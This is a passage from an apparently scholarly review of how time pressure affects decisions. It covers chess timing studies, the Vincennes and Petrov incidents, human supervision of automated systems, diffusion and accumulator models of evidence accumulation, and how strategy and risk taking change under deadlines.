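Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, found the same pattern in millions of online chess moves by players who were mostly amateurs. Within three-minute games, each extra second spent on a move was associated with a move about 0.04 pawns worse, a pawn being the unit in which chess programs measure an advantage. The result reversed when Howard compared three-minute games with five-minute games. The longer limit led players to spend 1.7 seconds more on each move, and their moves improved by about 0.03 pawns per extra second.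 This comparison is better evidence about cause, provided that the longer limit affects moves only by giving people more time.

Extra time helps only when there is a better option than the one that looks best at first glance. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, examined two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. In one, the move that looked best at first glance was the best, and players did not choose better moves in slower games. In the other, the move that looked best cut the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points, and players did choose better moves in slower games, up to a point. Weaker players benefited most, though strong players also improved.

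*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) found that extra time gave higher-rated players a larger relative benefit. This result and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If a weak player's error rate falls from 20% to 15% and a strong player's from 4% to 2%, the weak player avoids more errors, but the strong player eliminates a larger share of theirs.

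Anderson and colleagues studied chess endgames that computers have fully solved, so they could identify blunders, moves that throw away a win or a draw, with certainty. In three-minute games, the blunder rate barely changed until players had about ten seconds left, then rose sharply. The danger in the position mattered more than the time left. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced positions where the share of possible moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher.

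Experts therefore do play worse when they hurry. The harm is small unless their first idea is wrong, in which case they may lose the game. But finding the best move is not always worth the time it takes. On the website that Howard studied, a beep warns players when their time is running low. They then move faster and make bigger mistakes, but win more often than they would have without the warning.

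### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

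Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that after this report, stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort what they saw.

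Valid cues existed, since an airliner climbing along its usual route does not behave like an attacking fighter. But the captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on his crew's reports instead of looking at those cues himself. The reports were consistent with each other because they followed from one mistaken identification, and he may have correctly recognised the pattern in them. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle.

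Crews also had limited opportunities to practise. A crew can rehearse an air attack in a simulator, but it can't identify dozens of real airliners during a battle and find out each time whether it was right. The Navy responded to the disaster by starting a research programme on decisions under stress.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right; sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert.

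In interviews years later, Petrov said he had a gut feeling, but he also gave reasons. He thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and nothing else had confirmed the launches. He could not have learned to recognise a nuclear attack from experience, since nobody has that experience. But he was an engineer who knew the equipment, so his doubts about it were better founded than any feeling about American intentions.

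A rough calculation shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, the probability that an alarm was real would be

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

These numbers are only illustrative, and Petrov remembered thinking the odds were about even. At even odds, it would have been a matter of luck whether people remembered him as a hero or as the man who ignored an attack.

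A single outcome is weak evidence of how well someone decided. Suppose a good method of deciding is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%. One success raises the odds that the person used the good method by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). One failure is stronger evidence, because the poor method fails four times as often, but good methods fail too. The stronger criticism of the Vincennes crew is that the ship had correct altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, and they reported that it was descending. That would have been a mistake even if the aircraft had been a fighter.

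### Supervising a new system

Petrov was supervising a new automated system and had had little chance to learn what its mistakes looked like. People who supervise new systems today often have the same problem. Kahneman and Klein think that people need to monitor algorithms that replace human judgement, but add that people become less watchful once an algorithm is making the decisions. The people monitoring it would also need some way to learn to recognise its mistakes.

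Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 actions, and a supervisor reviews 100 actions a day. The supervisor will review about 25 mistakes a year. If they never learn about half of them, that leaves about 12 useful lessons a year, as many as a chess player can get in an evening. If the developers replace the system twice a year, the supervisor gets about six lessons per version, and what they learned from the old version may not apply to the new one.

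A supervisor who blocks an action usually can't find out whether it would have done any harm. An overcautious supervisor could therefore block harmless actions for years and take the system's safety record as proof that they were right.

Feedback on judgements is worse in some kinds of work than in others. Someone watching a warehouse robot sees immediately when it drops a box, but a reviewer of automated loan decisions may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and will never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

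## How does evidence build up to a choice in sequential sampling models?

In sequential sampling models, a person gathers noisy evidence over time and chooses when the total reaches the amount they require, called the decision threshold. The average speed at which evidence comes in is called the drift rate. Researchers estimate both from how often people are right and how long they take. A chess player who blunders with ten seconds left may have taken in less of the position than usual, or may have settled on a move while still unsure of it. Sequential sampling models can separate these explanations, at least for simple decisions, while the record of a game cannot.

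Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the idea of sequential sampling to wartime statistics. Alan Turing and Abraham Wald independently worked out that it is more efficient for an inspector checking a batch of goods to test items one at a time, stopping when the evidence is strong enough, than to fix the number of tests in advance. In 1958, Becker gave people a similar task using cards marked P or Q. Participants drew as many cards as they liked and then said which mixture the cards came from, for example one with two Ps for every Q or one with equal numbers.

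Wald's procedure for this task starts at even odds. A P is 4/3 times as likely under the first mixture as under the second (2/3 against 1/2), so each P multiplies the odds in favor of the first mixture by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. Someone who wants to be 95% sure stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favor of either mixture. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each P adds 0.29, each Q subtracts 0.41, and the thresholds lie at +2.94 and −2.94. Becker found that people behaved roughly as this procedure predicts.

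### From a random walk to a diffusion

In 1960 the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed that people do something similar when they look at a single picture or hear a single sound. The evidence takes a random walk, moving up or down one step at a time, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold above or below the starting point. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) illustrates this with thresholds ten steps away on either side. If each step has a 60% chance of going towards the correct answer, the standard formulas for random walks give 98% correct responses after an average of 48 steps. If weaker evidence lowers that chance to 55%, accuracy falls to 88% and the average rises to 76 steps. If the person then moves the thresholds to six steps away, the average falls to 32 steps and accuracy to 77%.

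The diffusion model is what this walk becomes when the steps are tiny and very frequent. If x is the evidence so far, it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the drift rate, s is the size of the noise and dW is a random nudge, as likely to be up as down. After t seconds without a decision rule, x would average vt, with a standard deviation of s√t. The average grows faster than the scatter, so waiting makes the evidence clearer, but a person has to wait four times as long to make it twice as clear.

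The walk starts at 0, midway between a threshold at +a for the correct answer and one at −a for the wrong answer. (Ratcliff and McKoon number their thresholds from 0 to a, so their a is twice this one.) The formulas in Holmes and Cohen (2014), in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, then come to

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

The decision time leaves out perceiving the signal and making the movement. The model lumps these together as non-decision time, which is a few tenths of a second in most laboratory tasks. With the noise s set to 1, the formulas give:

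| Drift rate v | Threshold a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.23 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 s |

The top three rows show the speed-accuracy trade-off. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 slows people by about half a second and raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 2 slows them by more than a second and raises accuracy by only 10 points. A higher drift rate, by contrast, makes people both faster and more accurate.

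The table also shows how to answer the question about the chess player, although chess is more complicated than this model. A person with a low threshold (third row) and a person with poor evidence (last row) are both right 73.1% of the time, but the first takes 0.23 seconds and the second 0.92. The spread of the times also helps distinguish the two. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, a change in drift rate typically moves the slow end of the distribution about four times as far as the fast end, while a change in threshold moves it about twice as far.

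People who expect one answer can start closer to its threshold. Suppose v, s and a all equal 1, and a person starts halfway to the threshold for the expected answer. If that answer is correct, they will be right 97% of the time and take 0.44 seconds on average. If it is wrong, they will be right only 64% of the time and take 0.79 seconds on average. This is one way to explain why people in Hick-Hyman experiments respond quickly to common signals and slowly to rare ones.

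In this simple version, errors take as long on average as correct answers, which is almost never true in real data. Roger Ratcliff's 1978 version let the drift rate vary from one decision to the next. When the rate is low, the response is more likely to be slow and wrong, so errors are slower than correct answers. Letting the starting point vary as well produces some fast errors, because a walk that begins near the wrong threshold can reach it almost immediately.

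Heitz describes the fast-guess model, a simpler alternative from 1966 in which people under pressure mix careful answers with random guesses. The model predicts that errors are always faster than correct answers, but some errors are not. In a 1972 experiment, Swensson set aside the responses that looked like guesses and found that accuracy on difficult problems still varied with response time.

### The fastest route to a given accuracy

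The diffusion process is optimal in the sense that, for any chosen level of accuracy, no other procedure reaches a decision in less time on average. This holds only when there are two possible answers and the quality of the evidence stays the same, both during a decision and from one decision to the next. Even then, individual decisions can take a long time, which is a serious drawback if there is a deadline.

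Nor does the guarantee settle how accurate to be. Holmes and Cohen consider people who earn a reward for each correct answer and have a fixed period to work in. Their reward rate is

accuracy/(mean decision time + D)

where D is the rest of the cycle, made up of non-decision time and the wait for the next problem. With v and s equal to 1 and D equal to two seconds, the best threshold is about 0.65. It gives 79% accuracy and 19.9 correct answers a minute. A careful person with a threshold of 2 is right 98% of the time but gets only 15 correct answers a minute.

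Holmes and Cohen review two experiments in which a total of 80 people tried to earn as much as they could. The 30% who earned most came close to the best possible balance between speed and accuracy. Most of the others were slower and more accurate than was best for their earnings. They may have disliked making mistakes, but a model in which people are unsure how long the delays between problems last fitted the data better. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, add that a threshold set too high reduces earnings less than one set too low by the same amount, so a person who is unsure should err on the side of caution. They also report that this excess caution shrinks with practice.

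The reward rate is a sensible measure of performance for someone who sorts hundreds of similar items, but not for a fire commander, who can't make up for losing a crew by deciding faster at the next fire.

### A race without noise

The linear ballistic accumulator, which Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote published in 2008, gives each option its own total of evidence. Each total rises in a straight line, without moment-to-moment noise, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. The only randomness is in each total's starting height and speed, which vary from one decision to the next.

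Suppose the threshold is 1, and the total for the correct option rises by 2 a second while the total for the wrong one rises by 1. If both start at 0, the correct option wins in half a second. If the wrong option starts at 0.7 and the correct one at 0.2, the wrong option wins, because it reaches the threshold in 0.3 seconds and the correct one takes 0.4. With a threshold of 2 and the same starting points, the correct option would win, taking 0.9 seconds while the wrong one takes 1.3. A higher threshold improves accuracy in the diffusion model by giving the noise time to average out, whereas in this model it makes a head start matter less.

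The diffusion model tracks the difference in evidence between two options, so evidence for one counts against the other. Models that keep a separate total for each option are easier to extend to a third or fourth, as Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) note in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*. They are also more convenient for studying work in which a person watches for several kinds of event at once.

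### Deadlines

In the earlier example, v, s and a all equal 1 and the non-decision time is 0.3 seconds. About 21% of that person's responses will take longer than 1.4 seconds. If responses later than that are useless, the person can lower the threshold, a, from 1 to 0.5, which cuts late responses to 0.3%. But their accuracy then drops from 88% to 73% on every decision, including those they would have finished in time with the higher threshold.

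Alternatively, the threshold can start high and fall over time. The chance of being right depends on the threshold's height when the evidence reaches it. With a drift rate of 1, that chance is 88% at a height of 1, 73% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. If the threshold reaches zero just before the deadline, a person who still has not decided will guess, which is better than giving no answer because a guess has an even chance of being right.

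An urgency signal can have the same effect without moving the threshold. Suppose the brain keeps a total for each option and adds a growing amount u(t) to both, whatever the evidence. The person chooses an option when its total x plus u(t) reaches the threshold a, which is the same as when x reaches a − u(t). *Of monkeys and men* describes other versions, in which the signal multiplies the evidence.

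Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, tested whether people do this. They showed 21 people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether most were drifting left or right. Participants earned half a cent for each correct answer and lost half a cent for each wrong one. Some blocks had no time limit, while in others anyone who had not answered within 1.4 seconds lost five cents.

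| | No deadline | 1.4-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 1.19 s | 0.70 s |
| Correct | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| Responses later than 1.4 s | 38.8% | 0.14% |

Sorting the responses by speed gives stronger evidence that the threshold fell over time, since the overall figures would also fit a threshold that was simply lower throughout. Under the deadline, accuracy fell steeply as responses got later, and by 1.4 seconds it was an estimated 50.4%, no better than guessing. Without a deadline, it fell only slightly. Accuracy peaked at 84.3% under the deadline, compared with 89.8% without it. People therefore seem to have lowered the threshold from the start and then let it fall further. The best-fitting model kept the average drift rate the same in both conditions.

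Scalp recordings suggested an urgency signal. A brain rhythm over the movement areas weakens as a person prepares to act. Under the deadline, this rhythm was weaker for both hands before the dots appeared. But for the hand that responded, it reached the same level in both conditions just before the response.

The best policy in this task is to keep the threshold nearly level and drop it sharply just before the deadline. The participants instead lowered their thresholds gradually, so they gave up accuracy earlier than they had to. They had practised with the deadline until they knew roughly when it would come, but people in emergencies often don't know how much time they have. In theory, the less precisely someone can time a deadline, the earlier their threshold should start to fall.

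### What neurons do when monkeys hurry

In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014) looked for the threshold in the brain. They trained two monkeys to judge moving dots and answer by looking at one of two targets. They encouraged speed by rewarding each correct answer immediately, and accuracy by holding the reward back for a moment after the dots appeared, so that a quick answer gained nothing. With the delayed reward, the monkeys took about 170 milliseconds longer to answer and made fewer mistakes.

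The researchers recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that helps control eye movements. While a monkey watched the dots, the firing rate rose, and it rose faster when more of the dots moved towards the target that the neuron represented. Just before the monkey looked at that target, firing reached about the same level whether the motion had been strong or weak. Both patterns would be expected if the firing rate tracked a running total of evidence as it approached a threshold.

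That final level was the same when the monkeys worked fast, though Hanks and colleagues had expected it to be lower. The neurons fired more strongly from early in the decision, whichever way the dots were moving, so less evidence was needed to reach it. In a diffusion model with fixed thresholds, fitted to the monkeys' choices, the required evidence fell by 43% overall (58% in one monkey and 23% in the other).

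A lower threshold in the equations can therefore correspond to higher activity in the brain. Hanks and colleagues studied only two monkeys and recorded different neurons in the fast and slow conditions, 35 in each. They only observed the neurons, so the recordings do not prove that this activity causes the monkeys to decide sooner. But Murphy and colleagues used a quite different measurement and found a similar pattern in people.

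### Fixed or falling thresholds?

In *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) report that the model with fixed thresholds has been tested for nearly 50 years, on everything from consumer choices to eyewitness testimony, without a systematic failure. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons across many experiments found some support for falling thresholds in highly trained monkeys but little in people.

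Deadlines do not always make the threshold fall visibly. Karşılar and colleagues gave ten people deadlines of 800 and 1,000 milliseconds in a dot task. The participants sped up, and about 90% of their answers were correct, compared with 94% to 96% without a deadline. But their accuracy declined only slightly for later responses and never approached chance, and a diffusion model with fixed thresholds could reproduce the decline. In theory, accuracy should fall earlier in people with a poorer sense of time, but it did not.

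Incentives probably explain much of the difference. A late answer in this experiment earned nothing, so a last-moment guess was worth about half a cent. For Murphy's participants, a guess was worth five cents because it avoided the penalty for a late answer. Karşılar and colleagues favour another explanation, which may also apply, that the shorter deadlines left too little time for a threshold to change within a decision.

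Penalties are not essential, however. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, studied four people over 40 sessions each. Partway through, the researchers began cancelling some trials before the person had answered, aiming for about one in ten, and disguised this as an ordinary interruption. The participants became faster and less accurate. Their thresholds already fell with elapsed time before the change, and they fell more steeply afterwards.

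A falling threshold can make sense without a deadline if problems vary in difficulty. A decision that takes a long time is probably a hard one, and waiting longer will add little. Difficulty varied unpredictably in this experiment, so the early results fit this reasoning. But the method assumes that problems with the same strength of motion always have the same drift rate. If drift rates varied at random, some of the apparent decline in the threshold could be an artefact, because low drift rates would produce slow, inaccurate answers even if the threshold stayed constant.

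In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing the evidence on the screen. Participants watched a pigeon wander at random towards one of two piles of seeds and pressed a key when they were willing to say which pile it was heading for. The pigeon's position at that moment, corrected for the delay in pressing the key, was the threshold.

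In stable conditions the threshold stayed nearly constant, falling only slightly. Participants raised it when mistakes became costly. They also adjusted it when the evidence became weaker or stronger in a predictable way, even in the middle of a decision. But when difficulty varied unpredictably from one trial to the next, they used almost the same flat threshold throughout. This is hard to reconcile with Kira's results, unless practice explains the difference. Kira's participants each completed more than 9,000 trials, while those in the pigeon study were online volunteers.

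The experiments suggest that people can use either kind of threshold. They lower it during a decision when late responses are penalized and they have had the chance to learn how much time they have. Otherwise they mostly keep it constant.

### Does hurrying also spoil the evidence?

If people under pressure lower only their threshold, the quality of the evidence they take in each second stays the same, but they stop sooner. Ratcliff and McKoon explain the effect of instructions to be fast or accurate this way, with no change in drift rate. The monkey recordings are consistent with this explanation, since the strength of the motion affected the neurons' firing equally in both conditions.

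Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, found that telling people to be fast in a brightness-judging task reduced both the amount of evidence they required and its quality. The result held in two different models and in a model-free test. The same pattern appeared in a task on recognising words and another on memory. Boag and colleagues report something similar from simulated ship surveillance, where tighter deadlines made evidence build up faster but less selectively.

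This disagreement matters in practice. Suppose hurrying halves the threshold from 1 to 0.5. With a drift rate of 1, accuracy falls to 73%. If the drift rate also drops to 0.8, accuracy falls to 69% and the average decision takes slightly longer than it would at a drift rate of 1. In that case, a designer who assumed that only the threshold changes would overestimate how well people perform under pressure.

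Drift rates may be lower when people hurry because they start accumulating evidence before they have properly taken in the picture. The earliest evidence would then be the worst, and fast decisions would rely on it most. This could happen even if people paid just as much attention, and it would matter more in tasks where the picture takes time to make out. It is not yet clear whether hurrying lowers the drift rate in general or whether the effect depends on the task.

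### When the wrong model fits

Thresholds and drift rates are estimates, and an unsuitable model can fit the data fairly well but still give the wrong values. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) give an example in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*. They reanalysed a 2020 experiment by Vassena and colleagues, in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of abstract images whose cash values they had learned beforehand. Vassena and colleagues had concluded that people lowered their threshold when a choice was hard, to answer in time. This would be a form of adaptive control, in which people adjust how they decide to suit the problem.

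Ritz and colleagues allowed the threshold to fall with time on every choice, and the effect disappeared. Hard choices now had, if anything, slightly higher thresholds. To see how the illusion arises, suppose everyone's threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 a second. An easy choice that takes 0.3 seconds ends with the threshold at 0.85, and a hard one that takes 0.8 seconds ends with it at 0.6. A model with fixed thresholds can't represent the fall, so fitting it gives a high threshold for easy choices and a low one for hard choices.

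The researchers checked this with artificial data from a model in which the threshold fell at the same rate on every choice, whatever the options were worth. The fixed-threshold analysis still made hard choices appear to have lower thresholds. Their own method tended to favor falling thresholds even for data they had generated with fixed ones, but this bias was about a tenth the size of the preference they found in the real data.

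The opposite mistake is also possible. Researchers often discard trials on which the participant missed the deadline. *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation* (Leng, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) found, in simulations with a deadline of 1.25 seconds, that this makes the estimated threshold too low and the estimated drift rate too high. A fixed threshold appeared to fall with time when about 5% of trials were missing, though the evidence for a fall was weak when only about 1% were missing. Including the probability of a missed response in the model solved the problem.

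Murphy's result is fairly safe from this criticism, because participants missed only about one deadline in 700. The drop in accuracy to chance is also visible in the raw responses, without fitting a diffusion model.

### Decisions that take longer than a second

Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the diffusion model only for single-stage, two-choice decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. Few decisions at work meet these conditions. An air traffic controller who has to judge whether two aircraft will come too close may find both on the screen, compare their altitudes, and then work out their speeds. If evidence accumulates separately in each stage, a single drift rate for the whole decision is an average over different activities.

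The models nevertheless fit such decisions well. Boag and colleagues review simulations of work such as air traffic control and ship surveillance, with average response times of 2 to 10 seconds, and report close fits throughout. They also cite simulation studies in which single-stage models closely fitted data from several stages, with response times averaging up to 7.4 seconds.

Boag and colleagues take this as reassurance that the models are robust. It also means that a close fit is little evidence that a decision has only one stage. The estimates are more useful as overall measures of how efficiently and how cautiously someone decides than as descriptions of the steps involved. The models can still fail a test. In one study, the fit differed greatly depending on whether the model assumed that people handled several items in parallel or one after another, and the wrong assumption fitted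 badly.

In traffic, the evidence changes during the decision. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on braking, crossing, overtaking and similar actions. Nearly all use models in which the drift rate varies as the situation unfolds, for example as an approaching car looms larger. Some models of braking have only one threshold, so they predict when a driver will brake but not whether the driver will do something else instead.

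*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. Its threshold depends on how many seconds away the oncoming car is, and falls towards zero as the car gets close. This is more realistic than a threshold that falls with time since the decision began, because a driver who first notices the car when it is two seconds away has to hurry from the start.

Bontje and colleagues found that evidence accumulation often explained the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a rule that people act as soon as a danger looks large enough, but it did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. Studies disagreed about whether falling thresholds improved the fit. Most studies that estimated the model's parameters pooled their participants, which can hide differences between drivers, and most of the 28 studies did not test the model on new data. A model with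 several adjustable parameters can fit one set of braking times and still predict the next set badly, so these results are promising but far from conclusive.

### Two accounts of fast decisions

The diffusion model and the RPD model describe different parts of a decision, and nobody has derived either from the other. The diffusion model takes the options as given and predicts which one a person will choose and how long the choice will take, usually no more than a second or two. It does not explain where the options come from or why one cue counts for more than another. The RPD model addresses both, for decisions that can take a minute or more, but it has no equation for how long recognition takes or how often it goes wrong.

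They are compatible, though. In the floor-collapse case, the heat, the quiet and the flames that kept coming back could each have added evidence that something was wrong, until the total was high enough for the captain to order everyone out. Expertise would then show up as a higher drift rate, because an experienced officer gets more evidence from the same cues. The fire officers' insistence that they did not compare options is consistent with this, since a model with a single threshold does not compare options.

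This is still only a plausible explanation, because the captain had to decide about that floor only once. To estimate a drift rate and a threshold, researchers normally need hundreds of similar decisions by the same person, each with a known right answer.

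## What does time pressure do to the way people decide?

People who are short of time can decide in the usual way but stop sooner, which in a sequential sampling model means lowering the threshold. They can also switch to a different method. The choice of method matters most when there are several options, each with advantages and drawbacks. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used a simulation to find which methods work best when time is short, then checked whether people use them.

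### Counting mental operations

Payne and colleagues broke each method down into elementary operations, such as reading a score, multiplying it by a weight, adding or comparing two numbers, or eliminating an option. They measured effort by counting these operations, assuming as a first approximation that each takes the same time.

Suppose a paramedic has to choose between four hospitals, each scored out of 10 on three attributes. The attributes are weighted by how much they matter.

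| Hospital | Closeness (weight 0.6) | Specialist care (weight 0.3) | Free beds (weight 0.1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7.3 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.1 |

To work out the weighted sum for one hospital, the paramedic reads three scores, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results, which takes eight operations. Each hospital after the first needs one more operation, to compare its total with the best so far. The whole table takes 35 operations, or 35 seconds at one second each. If the driver needs an answer after 17 seconds, the paramedic will have finished only A and B, and will choose B. A paramedic who looks only at closeness needs four readings and three comparisons, and chooses C, the best hospital, after seven seconds.

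Payne and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where the best option scores 1 and a random pick averages 0. The four hospitals average 5.775, so B scores (5.9 − 5.775)/(7.3 − 5.775) = 0.08, hardly better than a random pick. However, looking at only one attribute doesn't always work. If the three attributes mattered equally, D would be the best hospital, but someone who looked only at closeness would still choose C.

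The simulation applied ten methods to thousands of random problems, each with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. Without a limit, the weighted sum took 160 operations on average, while looking only at the most important attribute took 60. Payne and colleagues then stopped every method after 150, 100 or 50 operations. If a method had not finished, the simulation chose the best option so far or picked at random from those not yet eliminated. The table gives the accuracy of six of the methods with no limit and with the 50-operation limit.

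| Method | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 operations | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Sum without weights | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Most important attribute only | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Elimination, then weighted sum | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
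| First acceptable option | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Elimination by aspects starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. A tight time limit barely worsens its choices when the attributes have unequal weights, because it checks every option early on. The weighted sum evaluates one option fully before moving to the next, so time may run out before it reaches them all. Adding unweighted scores also takes options one at a time, but it covers more of them in the same time because it skips the multiplication.

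These figures are for problems in which one option could be worse than another on every attribute. When the researchers removed such options, the unweighted sum scored only 0.26 and 0.18 under the tightest time limit, while elimination by aspects scored 0.48 and 0.61, so no simple method was best in every case.

In the simulation, taking the first acceptable option did poorly throughout. The fire officers did something similar, but their experience helped them think of a good option first, and the simulation included no such experience.

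### What people look at when the clock is running

Payne and colleagues then had sixteen students choose from sets of four gambles, each with four possible prizes of up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the prizes and their probabilities, and a box opened only while the student held the mouse pointer over it. The software recorded which boxes the students opened, in what order and for how long. Half the problems had a 15-second limit, which was severe time pressure because students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds per problem. In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds.

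| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second group) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, students worked faster and perhaps became slightly more selective, but they searched in the same order as before. With 15 seconds, they were clearly more selective and also seemed to change strategy, shifting from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome, as in elimination by aspects. Payne and colleagues suggest that people respond to a shrinking deadline first by speeding up, then by selecting information, and finally by changing strategy.

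The evidence is good for the first two responses but weaker for a change of strategy. Search patterns were scored on an index from −1 (comparing gambles on one outcome at a time) to +1 (studying one gamble at a time). The 15-second limit moved the average only from −0.22 to −0.28, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Making one outcome much more likely than the others moved it much further, from −0.12 to −0.37. The proposed order of responses also rests on a comparison between two small groups of students, and nobody tested the same people under progressively tighter deadlines.

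With practice, the students became as accurate with the 15-second limit as without it. In the first half of the session, accuracy was 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. In the second half, it was 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. About ten rushed problems were enough practice, even though the students did not play any of their chosen gambles until the end. Someone facing an unfamiliar emergency lacks this practice, like a student on the first few problems.

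### Attention taken from somewhere else

People who speed up on one task may do so by taking attention away from another. Boag and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched a drone's view of five shipping lanes, partly hidden by cloud, and classified passing ships by the cranes, masts and lifeboats on deck. They also had to respond whenever a simple signal appeared, a standard measure of spare attention. Tighter deadlines raised the drift rate for classifying ships but lowered it for responding to the signal, a decline that an employer measuring only the ship decisions would have missed.

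The extra attention did not fully make up for the lost time, because evidence for the wrong answers also built up faster. Suppose evidence normally builds up at 2.0 units a second for the correct answer and 0.8 for the wrong one, and hurrying raises these rates to 2.2 and 1.4. The average rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8, so the person answers sooner, but the gap between the rates shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8, so they make more mistakes.

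Having to remember to do something later can also take up attention. In simulated air traffic control, participants judged whether aircraft would come too close to each other while keeping a deferred task in mind. Remembering the task lowered the drift rate for spotting conflicts, so their decisions were slower and less accurate. This hurt performance most when deadlines were short. If a controller normally takes three to six seconds to decide and the deferred task adds half a second, every decision will still meet a ten-second deadline, but those that used to take more than five and a half seconds will miss a six-second deadline.

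Participants could partly control how much the deferred task impaired conflict detection. The impairment was smaller when they prioritized conflict detection and larger when they prioritized the deferred task. Earlier experiments had found little evidence of impairment, probably because their tasks were so easy that people had attention to spare.

### Do people take more risks?

Time pressure might also change how much risk people are willing to accept. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, with 65,574 participants. People took fewer risks under time pressure in 61.5% of the effects and more in 38.5%. A split this uneven would be unlikely if time pressure had no effect and the results were independent. But many of the effects came from the same papers, so the results may not be independent, and counting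 the direction of effects does not measure their size.

Belli and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences between the studies:

| Feature of the study | Risk taking under time pressure |
|---|---|
| Absolute rather than relative time constraint | Higher |
| Ambiguous rather than objective time constraint | Lower |
| People read about the risks rather than learning them from experience | Lower |
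| Outcomes framed as losses rather than gains | Lower |
| People choose between options rather than reporting their attitude to risk | Lower |

According to Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, time pressure may increase risk taking in cultures that put economic and physical security first, because people there have fewer resources to cope with a loss. It may reduce risk taking where people have enough to absorb losses.

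Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, asked 40 students to choose between a certain amount and a gamble. When the amounts were losses, time pressure reduced the share of risky choices from 38% to 32%, although the researchers had predicted an increase. In a second experiment, where people learned the odds by trying out the options, time pressure made no difference. Firefighters and pilots learn about many risks from experience, so results from written gambles may not apply to them.

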